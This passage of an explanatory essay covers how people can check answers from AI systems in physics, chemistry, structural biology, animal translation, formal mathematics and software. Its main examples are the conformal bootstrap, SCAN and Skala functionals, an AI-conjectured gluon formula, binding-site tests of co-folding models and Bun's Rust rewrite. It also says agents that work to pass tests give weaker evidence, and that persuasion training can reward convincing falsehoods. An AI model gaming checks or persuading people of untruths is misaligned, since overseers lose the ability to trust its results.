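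Two numbers, Δσ and Δε, determine the main exponents. At the critical temperature, the correlation between two magnets a distance r apart falls as 1/r^(2Δσ). Δε plays the same role for the local energy. Long before physicists could calculate these numbers precisely, they could state conditions that the numbers must satisfy:

- Symmetry: at the critical temperature, the pattern of magnets looks statistically the same at every scale. Physicists assume a stronger symmetry, conformal invariance, which covers every transformation that preserves angles.
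- Positivity: some unknown coefficients are squares of real numbers, so they can't be negative.
- Consistency: physicists can calculate the correlation among four points by first combining the points in pairs, and the result must be the same whichever pairs they choose.

For four magnets, the consistency condition takes the form

Σ λ²F = 0.

Each F is a function that physicists can calculate for a given set of exponents, and each λ² is an unknown coefficient that can't be negative, except for one that is known to be 1. The equation must hold for every arrangement of the four points, so it amounts to infinitely many equations. The conformal bootstrap uses them as follows:

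1. Suppose some values for Δσ and Δε.
2. Write out a large number of the equations that these values imply.
3. Search by computer for weights that combine the equations into one where no term can be negative and at least one is positive. The terms then can't add up to zero, so the supposed values are impossible.
4. Repeat for other values, and keep those that the search can't exclude.

For a small example, let a and b be unknown numbers that can't be negative, and take the equations

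1 + 3a − b = 0  and  1 − a + 2b = 0.

Each equation has a solution on its own, such as a = 0 and b = 1 for the first, and a = 1 and b = 0 for the second. But adding them, with a weight of 1 on each, gives 2 + 2a + b = 0, which is impossible. As with the upper bound on the bakery's profit, anyone who has the weights can check the result.

Many other theories satisfy the same general conditions. Physicists single out the Ising model by adding the observation that an experimenter has to adjust only the temperature and the magnetic field to bring a magnet to its critical point. In the theory, this means only two quantities of the relevant kind have a Δ below 3.

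The programme began with the modest aim, set out in *Conformal Bootstrap in Three Dimensions?* (2011), of improving on the ε-expansion, an older approximation. *Solving the 3D Ising Model with the Conformal Bootstrap* (2012) began the calculations. The table shows how the estimates of Δσ have narrowed since then, with a conventional computer simulation for comparison.

| Calculation | Δσ |
|---|---|
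| Bootstrap, 2014 | 0.518154 ± 0.000015 |
| Bootstrap, 2016 | 0.5181489 ± 0.0000010 |
| Bootstrap, 2024 | 0.518148806 ± 0.000000024 |
| Monte Carlo simulation | 0.518142 ± 0.000020 |

The first value, from *Solving the 3d Ising Model with the Conformal Bootstrap II* (2014), isn't a strict bound, because the calculation located the model by an abrupt change in the solutions. The second, from *Precision Islands in the Ising and O(N) Models* (2016), comes from a small region of allowed values. The third is from *Bootstrapping the 3d Ising Stress Tensor* (2024), which also gives Δε as 1.41262528 ± 0.00000029. In that paper, Chang, Dommes and colleagues recomputed the 2016 region and found that it had been slightly too small.

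If an AI system claimed that Δσ was 0.5181493, the 2016 bounds would allow the claim and the 2024 bounds would reject it.

The latest improvement came when Chang and colleagues added a new kind of equation, conditions on the stress tensor, which describes how energy and momentum flow. This raised the number of four-point correlations from three to nine and reduced the uncertainty in Δσ about fortyfold. It was unclear whether more equations from the old set would have kept shrinking the region, and Chang and colleagues explain that any fixed, finite set of consistency conditions can narrow the answer only so far.

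The bootstrap's error bars are rigorous in that the calculation excludes every value outside them, provided that its assumptions hold. The programme took conformal invariance as a hypothesis. The simulation supports this hypothesis because it doesn't rely on conformal invariance and its value agrees with the bootstrap's, although its uncertainty is over 800 times as large.

### Exact conditions on density functionals

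Chemists know many conditions on another unknown answer, the exchange-correlation functional, but these leave much more freedom. To predict whether a reaction will happen or how strongly a drug binds, chemists need the energy of the electrons in a molecule. The Schrödinger equation gives this energy, but the computation needed to solve it grows exponentially with the number of electrons. Density functional theory replaces the full description of the electrons with their density at each point in space. It would be exact if chemists knew the exchange-correlation functional. A functional takes a whole function and returns a number, and this one takes the density and returns part of the energy.

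Nobody has a usable formula for this functional, but theorists have proved many facts about it. Some resemble the invariants in earlier sections:

- Scaling: squeezing the density to half its width in every direction doubles the exchange part of the energy.
- Limiting case: the correlation part is zero for a single electron, which has no other electrons to avoid.
- Additivity: the energies of two systems far apart add up.
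- Bound: the energy can't fall below a limit that Elliott Lieb and Stephen Oxford proved.

Sun, Ruzsinszky and Perdew (2015), in *Strongly Constrained and Appropriately Normed Semilocal Density Functional*, built a functional called SCAN that meets 17 such conditions, all the known ones that a functional of its type can meet. SCAN is semilocal, so the contribution from each point depends only on the density, how steeply it changes, and the electrons' kinetic energy there.

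The 17 conditions didn't determine the formula. The team wrote that there are "still infinitely many ways to satisfy these constraints", so they set seven remaining parameters using systems where a semilocal functional can be very accurate, such as atoms of neon and argon. They didn't fit SCAN to any molecule or solid held together by chemical bonds. The table compares SCAN's average errors with those of three earlier functionals.

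| Functional | Energy to split molecules into atoms (kcal/mol) | Energy barriers of reactions (kcal/mol) | Spacing in crystals (ångströms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBE | 22.2 | 9.2 | 0.059 |
| TPSS | 5.8 | 8.7 | 0.043 |
| M06L | 5.2 | 4.1 | 0.069 |
| SCAN | 5.7 | 7.7 | 0.016 |

TPSS meets 13 of the 17 conditions. SCAN predicts the splitting of molecules no better than TPSS does, but it is much better on crystals. The four extra conditions may not explain all of this improvement, because Sun and colleagues also changed the systems they used to set the parameters. M06L has 35 parameters fitted to chemical data. It does best on molecules and barriers, which resemble that data, and worst on crystals, which don't. This suggests that exact conditions are most useful for cases unlike those a functional was fitted to.

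SCAN's barrier errors are far above the 1 kcal/mol that chemists call chemical accuracy. The exact functional is non-local, so the contribution from one point can depend on the density elsewhere. A semilocal formula therefore cannot be exactly right, even if it passes all 17 checks.

### Functionals that learn from data

DeepMind's DM21 functional (Kirkpatrick et al., 2021) was trained partly on examples of an exact condition, which is that a system's energy should change in a straight line between its values at whole numbers of electrons. Many earlier functionals violate this condition.

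*Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's Skala, which relies much more on data. Its developers built in only a few conditions and trained version 1.1 on about 400,000 accurate energy differences. The table gives errors on GMTKN55, a collection of 55 chemistry test sets. The functional r²SCAN is a smoother successor to SCAN. According to *Construction of meta-GGA functionals through restoration of exact constraint adherence* (2021), it keeps SCAN's conditions except for one detail of how exchange behaves when the density varies slowly.

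| Functional | Exact conditions | Weighted error (kcal/mol) |
|---|---|---|
| r²SCAN | All of SCAN's but one | 7.25 |
| DM21 | Fractional electrons, taught by example | 3.97 |
| Skala 1.1 | A few built in, including scaling at high density, additivity and the Lieb–Oxford bound | 2.80 |

The best conventional functional in the comparison, ωB97M-V, had an error of 3.23 but takes more computation than Skala. Luise and colleagues also cite a 2026 functional, partly built from neural networks, with an error of 2.47. That functional and DM21 were both trained on parts of GMTKN55, which may make their errors look smaller. Skala's developers removed molecules that matched the test sets from its training data, except those with one or two atoms.

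They also used an exact condition to test what Skala had learned. Electrons move faster when they avoid one another, so the kinetic part of the correlation energy should be positive. Skala didn't have this condition built in. It mostly violated the condition for the atoms tested when trained only on the energies needed to split molecules into atoms, but consistently satisfied it when trained on the full data. This result is better evidence than it would be if training had enforced the condition. But the condition is not strict here, because Skala's method of calculation divides the energy slightly differently from the theory behind the proof.

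Skala's largest error on any of the 55 test sets was 12.7 kcal/mol, on problems where approximate functionals make an electron repel itself. The exact functional cancels this false repulsion completely.

### Why the conditions settle one case and not the other

One invariant can narrow down an answer more than a dozen others together. Suppose an unknown curve f rises from f(0) = 0 to f(1) = 1. A dozen facts about its slope at the two ends would still leave infinitely many possible curves. The linearity rule from earlier, f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y), leaves only a straight line, because it connects the value at every point to the values at others.

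The bootstrap equations work more like this rule. The same exponents appear in all of them, so a wrong exponent affects every equation. The other unknowns can't easily offset the error, because their coefficients can't be negative. Physicists also want only a few numbers from the calculation.

A density functional has to give the right energy for every density. Most of the proven conditions concern special cases, such as a single electron or a uniform gas, or only set limits. A functional can satisfy them all and still give the wrong energy for a water molecule. SCAN's formula handles the remaining cases by interpolating between ones that theorists know more about.

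The exact functional does have a complete definition. For a given density, it comes from finding the lowest energy among all quantum states with that density, not counting the electrons' attraction to the nuclei. Applying this definition is as hard as solving the original problem, so an overseer can't use it as a check. Chemists instead use accurate calculations on small molecules to supply what the conditions leave open. These calculations are hardest to produce at scale for strongly correlated systems, where the electrons' motions depend heavily on one another. Luise and colleagues say that extending Skala to these systems will require new scientific and computational advances.

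## Which invariants exist where AI systems may exceed people

Physicists and chemists could state exact conditions for the Ising model and for density functionals because a complete theory already defines the right answers. People overseeing AI systems in other fields often lack such a theory.

Exceeding people also means different things in different fields. Chess and Go engines have beaten the best human players for years. In mathematics, Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its GPT-6 Astra model solved or made "substantial progress" on problems that had been open for decades. In software, one programmer used a Claude model to rewrite half a million lines of code in 11 days, and estimated that three engineers would have needed about a year.

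Nobody predicts the weather or the structure of a protein unaided, so researchers compare AI systems with older programs. AlphaFold3 predicts where a small molecule sits in a protein. On one benchmark, it came within 2 ångströms of the measured position 80.5% of the time, and 93.2% when it was told which pocket the molecule binds to. A conventional program given the binding site reaches about 60%. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* cites the AlphaFold3 figures but notes concerns about overlap with the training data.

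In other fields the comparison is harder. Nobody can score a forecast for 2036 yet, and no person can translate the calls of sperm whales. Experimenters can count how many people an AI system and a human each persuade, and in some experiments the system has persuaded more. But that count doesn't show whether the new beliefs were true.

The table gives examples of the invariants available in each field.

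| Field | Comparing answers with one another | Comparing an answer with known facts | Working back to the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board games | Mirrored positions have equal value (hard) | Computers have solved chess endgames with few pieces (hard) | Play out a claimed forced win against every defence (hard) |
| Forecasting | The chances of an event and its opposite add to one (hard) | Similar events had a certain frequency in the past (soft) | None |
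| Mathematics | Two theorems can't contradict each other (hard) | A general result must agree with proven special cases (hard) | Check a formal proof by machine (hard) |
| Theoretical physics | Symmetries of the theory (hard) | Units, limiting cases and conservation laws (hard) | Substitute a solution into the theory's equations (hard) |
| Weather and molecular simulation | A rotated molecule has the same energy (hard) | The mass of dry air stays constant (hard) | Substitute the result into the equations of motion (soft, because of limited resolution) |
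| Protein and drug structure | Destroying a binding site should dislodge the molecule (soft) | Atoms can't overlap (hard) | Ask another model which protein would have this structure (soft) |
| Software | A new version behaves like the old one (soft if the old one has bugs) | The code obeys the language's rules (hard) | Decompressing a compressed file restores it (hard) |
| Unknown languages | Translated segments make more sense in order (soft) | Calls made while feeding may concern food (soft) | Translate back with a model (soft) |
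| Persuasion | True claims should be easier to argue for than their opposites (soft) | Quoted facts match the records (hard) | None |

A hard invariant isn't necessarily a powerful one. For instance, the quoted facts in a misleading speech can all be accurate.

### A formula for gluons

In theoretical physics, an overseer can combine several hard invariants with a direct calculation. In *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026), Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues used both to check a formula that an AI system had proposed. Two of the five authors worked at OpenAI, which made the system.

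Gluons carry the strong force. Physicists use a scattering amplitude to calculate the probability that one set of particles turns into another when they collide. Each gluon has plus or minus helicity, depending on whether its spin points along or against its direction of motion. Physicists had often presumed that the amplitude was zero when exactly one gluon had minus helicity, at least at tree level, the approximation that leaves out diagrams with closed loops.

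The usual argument that the amplitude is zero depends on choosing a reference direction that makes every term vanish. Guevara and colleagues noticed that this choice is impossible when the gluons' momenta line up in a way they call half-collinear. This alignment requires complex momenta or a spacetime with two time dimensions, so the result doesn't describe an ordinary particle collision.

They derived a recursion, a rule that builds the amplitude for many gluons from those for fewer. It is equivalent to adding up all the Feynman diagrams, which represent the ways the particles can interact. For six gluons, the result already had 32 terms. But in the region where one minus-helicity gluon decays into the others, the results for three to six gluons simplified to short products. GPT-5.2 Pro conjectured the formula for any number n:

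A(1, 2, …, n) = ∏ ½[s(m, m + 1) + s(1, 2…m)], with m running from 2 to n − 1.

Here an arrow in a plane represents each gluon's momentum, and the arrows add up to zero. The sign s(i, j) is +1 if the shorter turn from arrow j to arrow i is anticlockwise, and −1 if it is clockwise. The term s(1, 2…m) compares arrow 1 with the sum of arrows 2 to m. Each factor is −1, 0 or 1, so the amplitude is too.

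The physicists checked five properties that the amplitudes must have:

- Cyclicity: moving the first gluon to the end of the order changes nothing.
- Reflection: reversing the order multiplies the amplitude by (−1)ⁿ.
- U(1) decoupling: the amplitudes for every position of gluon 1 among the others add to zero.
- Kleiss–Kuijf relations: certain other sums of amplitudes are also zero.
- Weinberg's soft theorem: as one gluon's energy approaches zero, the amplitude approaches the amplitude without that gluon, multiplied by a known factor.

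As an example of U(1) decoupling, let arrow 1 be (−3, −4) and arrows 2, 3 and 4 be (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 3). The formula gives 1 for the order 1234, −1 for 1342 and 0 for 1423, and these values add to zero as required.

The checks differ in which wrong answers they can exclude. The physicists used cyclicity to extend the formula to regions where a different gluon has the minus helicity, so it could not also test the formula. Reflection, U(1) decoupling and the Kleiss–Kuijf relations would all hold if the amplitude were zero everywhere, as physicists had often presumed, or if the right formula were multiplied by seven. The soft theorem rules out both, because it links each amplitude to one with fewer gluons and ultimately to the three-gluon amplitude, which physicists already knew was not zero.

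The recursion gives the actual values, so the physicists could check the formula against them by hand, but only for the cases they try. An internal OpenAI model supplied a proof that holds for every n. The proof shows that in this region all but one of the recursion's terms vanish and the remaining term equals the product.

The invariants were still useful after the proof. The proof starts from the recursion, so a mistake in deriving the recursion could have produced a valid proof of a wrong formula. The five invariants follow from the definition of the amplitude rather than from the recursion, and the physicists checked that the recursion's solutions satisfy them.

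*Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026) later extended the result to gravity. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) explains why the amplitudes usually vanish for more than three particles, and cites the half-collinear case as an exception.

### Removing a protein's binding site

Drug designers want to know where a small molecule, or ligand, attaches to a protein. Co-folding models predict the protein's shape and the ligand's position together. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested four of them by altering the binding site so that the ligand should no longer fit. They changed every amino acid in contact with the ligand in one of three ways:

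- Removal: replace each with glycine, which has almost no side chain to hold the ligand.
- Packing: replace each with phenylalanine, whose bulky ring fills the pocket.
- Inversion: replace each with an amino acid that has very different properties.

They began with CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies energy in cells. After removal, all four models still put ATP in the same place, even though the positively charged amino acids that had anchored it were gone. After packing, RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 left it entirely inside the filled pocket. Several predictions had overlapping atoms, which breaks a hard invariant and is wrong regardless of whether or where the ligand should bind.

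CDK2 was in the models' training data, so the team repeated the tests on a structure of another protein, MEK1, that was not in the data. Three of the models again kept the ligand in nearly the same position after every change. RoseTTAFold All-Atom had failed to place the ligand correctly even in the original protein.

The team then altered 285 protein–ligand pairs and ran AlphaFold3 on them. In more than half of the cases where its original prediction was correct to within 2 ångströms, AlphaFold3 still predicted the same ligand position. Its confidence score did little to distinguish these cases. Among predictions with confidence above 80, 78% were correct for the original proteins, and 42% to 52% still placed the ligand in its original position after the binding site was disrupted.

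These failures are strong evidence that the models rely partly on remembered patterns, but each is weaker evidence than a broken conservation law. Masters and colleagues based their expectation that the ligand would leave on general chemistry and didn't make the altered proteins in a laboratory. Glycine leaves the protein's backbone in place, and the backbone might still hold some ligands. Packing is a more reliable test because the new side chains occupy the space where the ligand was.

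A pass is weak evidence of accuracy, because a model that placed the ligand at random would nearly always move it after the change. Models can also respond to some changes and not others. When the team added methyl groups to a sugar, gradually removing its ability to form hydrogen bonds, Chai-1 moved the sugar out of the pocket after the first addition. AlphaFold3 moved it gradually, and Boltz-1 was the slowest to respond.

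### Translating animals without a reference

For an unknown language, an overseer has neither correct translations nor a physical theory. Project CETI, which studies sperm whales, funded earlier theoretical work on translating without matched texts, *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (2022). Orr Paradise, David Gruber and Adam Kalai (2025), in *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators*, then proposed a way to judge such a translator from its English output alone:

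1. Divide a recording into segments, such as the turns of a conversation.
2. Translate each segment separately.
3. Compare the translations in their original order with the same translations shuffled.
4. Count how often the original order makes more sense.

The method targets hallucinations, fluent translations that have nothing to do with the original. If a translator invents an unrelated sentence for each segment, the original order should win only half the time, and the chance of it winning at least 70 of 100 independent comparisons would be about 1 in 25,000. The translator must handle each segment separately, because a system with access to the whole recording could invent a coherent story.

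To find out whether the score tracks accuracy, the team tested it on human languages with little available data and on constructed languages. These languages have reference translations, so the team could compare the shuffle score with a standard reference-based score. The two scores correlated highly.

This is good evidence that the method can rank translators of human languages, but it may not work for whale calls. If the order of the calls carries no meaning, a perfect translation will make as much sense shuffled as in order, and the test will wrongly flag it as a bad translation.

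A wrong translation can also pass the shuffle test if its errors are consistent. Suppose whales discuss finding, chasing and eating squid, and the system translates this as finding, courting and marrying a partner. The translation makes sense only in the right order, but it is about the wrong subject. A system might also pass by building a story from a clue such as calls getting louder. The test is therefore much better at detecting inventions unrelated to the calls than at confirming what the animals mean.

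### Machine-checked proofs

In mathematics, an overseer can sometimes have a computer check the whole argument. In the programming language Lean, each step of a proof must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a checker verifies every step. The check does not depend on how someone found the proof.

A machine-checked proof is the limiting case of a check, because a false formal statement cannot pass unless the checker has a fault or someone has added a false axiom. Without such an error, P(pass | wrong) is essentially zero and the likelihood ratio has no upper limit. Unlike with an ordinary hard invariant, a pass is conclusive, but a failure may only mean that nobody has written the proof out in enough detail.

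On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, and that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof.

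A day later, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised fourteen others. These numbers don't give an error rate, because experts had not had time to read most of the collection.

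Reading them is slow even for specialists. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area. He found seven relevant, and only one had been formally verified. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expected most of the proofs to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) adds that he was concerned about the results without Lean proofs.

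### What a Lean proof leaves unverified

Someone has to translate the theorem into Lean, and a mistake there can produce a valid proof of the wrong statement. Even if the statement is right, the Lean proof may not confirm the argument that people read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example. The claim is that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. This is true, but their deliberately faulty proof factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)². Setting x to 0 exposes the mistake, because p(0) is 1 and the factored version gives −1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to write this proof in Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and the proof passed. The theorem was right and the Lean proof was right, but the written proof was still wrong.

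They found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The proof is meant to show that a smooth flow can break down in a finite time. One lemma in the written proof bounds a function's first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean result needs m + 5 and is therefore weaker. Another bound differs in both form and argument.

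Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. They claim that the code doesn't verify the written proof, but not that the written proof is wrong. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs, as the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports.

The difference matters if mathematicians want to reuse the written argument. A later paper might rely on the lemma with m + 4 derivatives, which the cited Lean code doesn't prove. Lean also can't check whether a theorem is new or important.

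Outsiders can't run any of these checks if the proof is secret. In late October, OpenAI said its model had proved the mathematical existence of Yang–Mills theory, which describes gluons. But it withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it.

### Replacing a program without changing what it does

A different kind of check was possible for Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Bun was written in Zig, a programming language that leaves most memory management to the programmer, and Bun's developers kept having to fix crashes and memory leaks. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used an early version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun into Rust, whose compiler rejects many such errors. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude.

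The invariant was that the new program should behave like the old one. Bun's tests were written in a third language, TypeScript, so they could run on either version. Willison (2026) calls this a crucial enabling factor. On one version of Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests that made nearly 1.4 million checks. The Claude agents kept correcting the new code until every test passed on all six platforms, and Sumner confirmed that none had been skipped.

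After he merged the new code, the team found and fixed 19 regressions, cases where something that used to work no longer did. In one, the old program could track 8.4 million file names, but the new one stopped at 270,272. In another, the translation put a necessary operation inside a debugging check. Rust leaves such checks out of the released program, so the operation ran during debugging but not for users.

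The tests cover only a sample of the program's behaviour, and passing them is weaker evidence about the untested behaviour because the agents had worked to pass those tests. At least two other Claude agents checked every change for bugs. They caught some that compiled without errors, but models of the same kind may miss the same bugs.

Agreement with the old program is a soft invariant because the old program has bugs. The new version fixes 128 of them, and a test that required identical behaviour would count those fixes as errors.

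The Rust compiler provides a hard invariant that covers less. In code that follows its safety rules, it rules out certain memory errors for every possible input, including untested ones. About 4% of Bun's Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the programmer must guarantee some of this memory safety instead. The compiler also accepts programs that are memory-safe but behave incorrectly, such as one that stops at 270,272 file names.

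| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves unverified |
|---|---|---|
| Lean proof | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether it is the intended statement, and whether the written proof is right |
| Bun's test suite | The new program gives the required results in the tested cases | Untested cases, and any mistakes in the tests |
| Rust compiler | Safe code avoids certain memory errors on every input | Whether the program does what its users want |

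### Where strong checks come from

The strongest checks in these examples need a precise definition of a correct answer and a practical way to test for it. Both exist for Lean proofs and proposed factorisations. For gluons, the theory defines the amplitude, and physicists can use the recursion to calculate it without relying on the AI system.

A precise definition of an answer isn't enough to produce it. The rules of chess determine the value of every position, but nobody can search all the continuations of an ordinary middlegame. Applying the definition of the exact density functional likewise takes too much computation.

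In software, the definition may cover only part of what people want. A programmer can state exactly what a sorting program should do, but Bun's users depend on many behaviours that nobody has written down. The old program substituted for a full specification, though some of its behaviour was wrong.

Fields that people judge by long-run outcomes usually lack a practical test. An overseer can't work backwards from a forecast for 2036 to check whether it is right, and it may take years to learn whether a persuasive speech about a new policy was wise. Forecasting is a partial exception because it has exact rules for whether forecasts are consistent with one another, though consistent forecasts can still be wrong.

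How long it takes to observe the outcome matters more than whether the field is formal. Weather forecasters have few invariants that can identify the right forecast, but they can compare tomorrow's forecast with tomorrow's weather. Biochemists can measure a protein's structure, though this is much more expensive. Invariants matter most when such measurements are too slow, too expensive or impossible.

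### Whether these checks speed up progress

Strong checks may also help systems improve. An engineer can have a model attempt thousands of problems and reward the attempts that pass the tests or proof checker, without paying an expert to grade them. This could partly explain the recent progress in mathematics and programming. Earlier experiments with round trips support part of this explanation, since rewarding a model for recovering a hidden number improved its mathematics about as much as rewarding it for correct answers.

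AI systems can improve rapidly without strong invariants. AlphaFold3 learned largely from measured structures, and most AI weather models learn from records of past weather. A system could also learn persuasion by trying many messages and recording which ones changed people's minds. That data is easy to collect in large amounts, but it rewards convincing messages whether or not they are true.

Mathematics and programming have other advantages. People have published large amounts of code and worked solutions, and AI companies have strong commercial reasons to make their systems better at programming. Progress in these fields is also easier to see. If systems improved equally at mathematics and political judgment, researchers could demonstrate the improvement in mathematics with a proof but might need years to demonstrate the one in political judgment.

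The most direct test would be to train two copies of the same model on the same problems with equal computing power. One would receive rewards from an automatic check, and the other from human graders who made no more mistakes than the check but could grade only as many answers as a fixed budget allowed. If the first copy improved much more, the larger volume of feedback would be a likely cause. Experts who didn't know which copy wrote each answer would have to grade both on new problems, because scoring them with the automatic check would favour the copy trained on it.

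Comparing branches of mathematics would help too. Lean's library covers some branches better than others, and proofs in the well-covered branches are easier to check. If such checks drive progress, systems should improve faster in those branches than in branches with similar amounts of published work but poorer coverage. Progress should also speed up after a branch's coverage improves, not before. But training on one branch might improve a model's reasoning in others, which would make the effect of checking look smaller than it is.

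Researchers could take a first look at this using OpenAI's 4,000 problems, by comparing the model's success rate in each branch of mathematics with how easily Lean can check proofs there. They would need the failures as well as the successes, and Sutherland has called on OpenAI to publish the problems its model couldn't solve.
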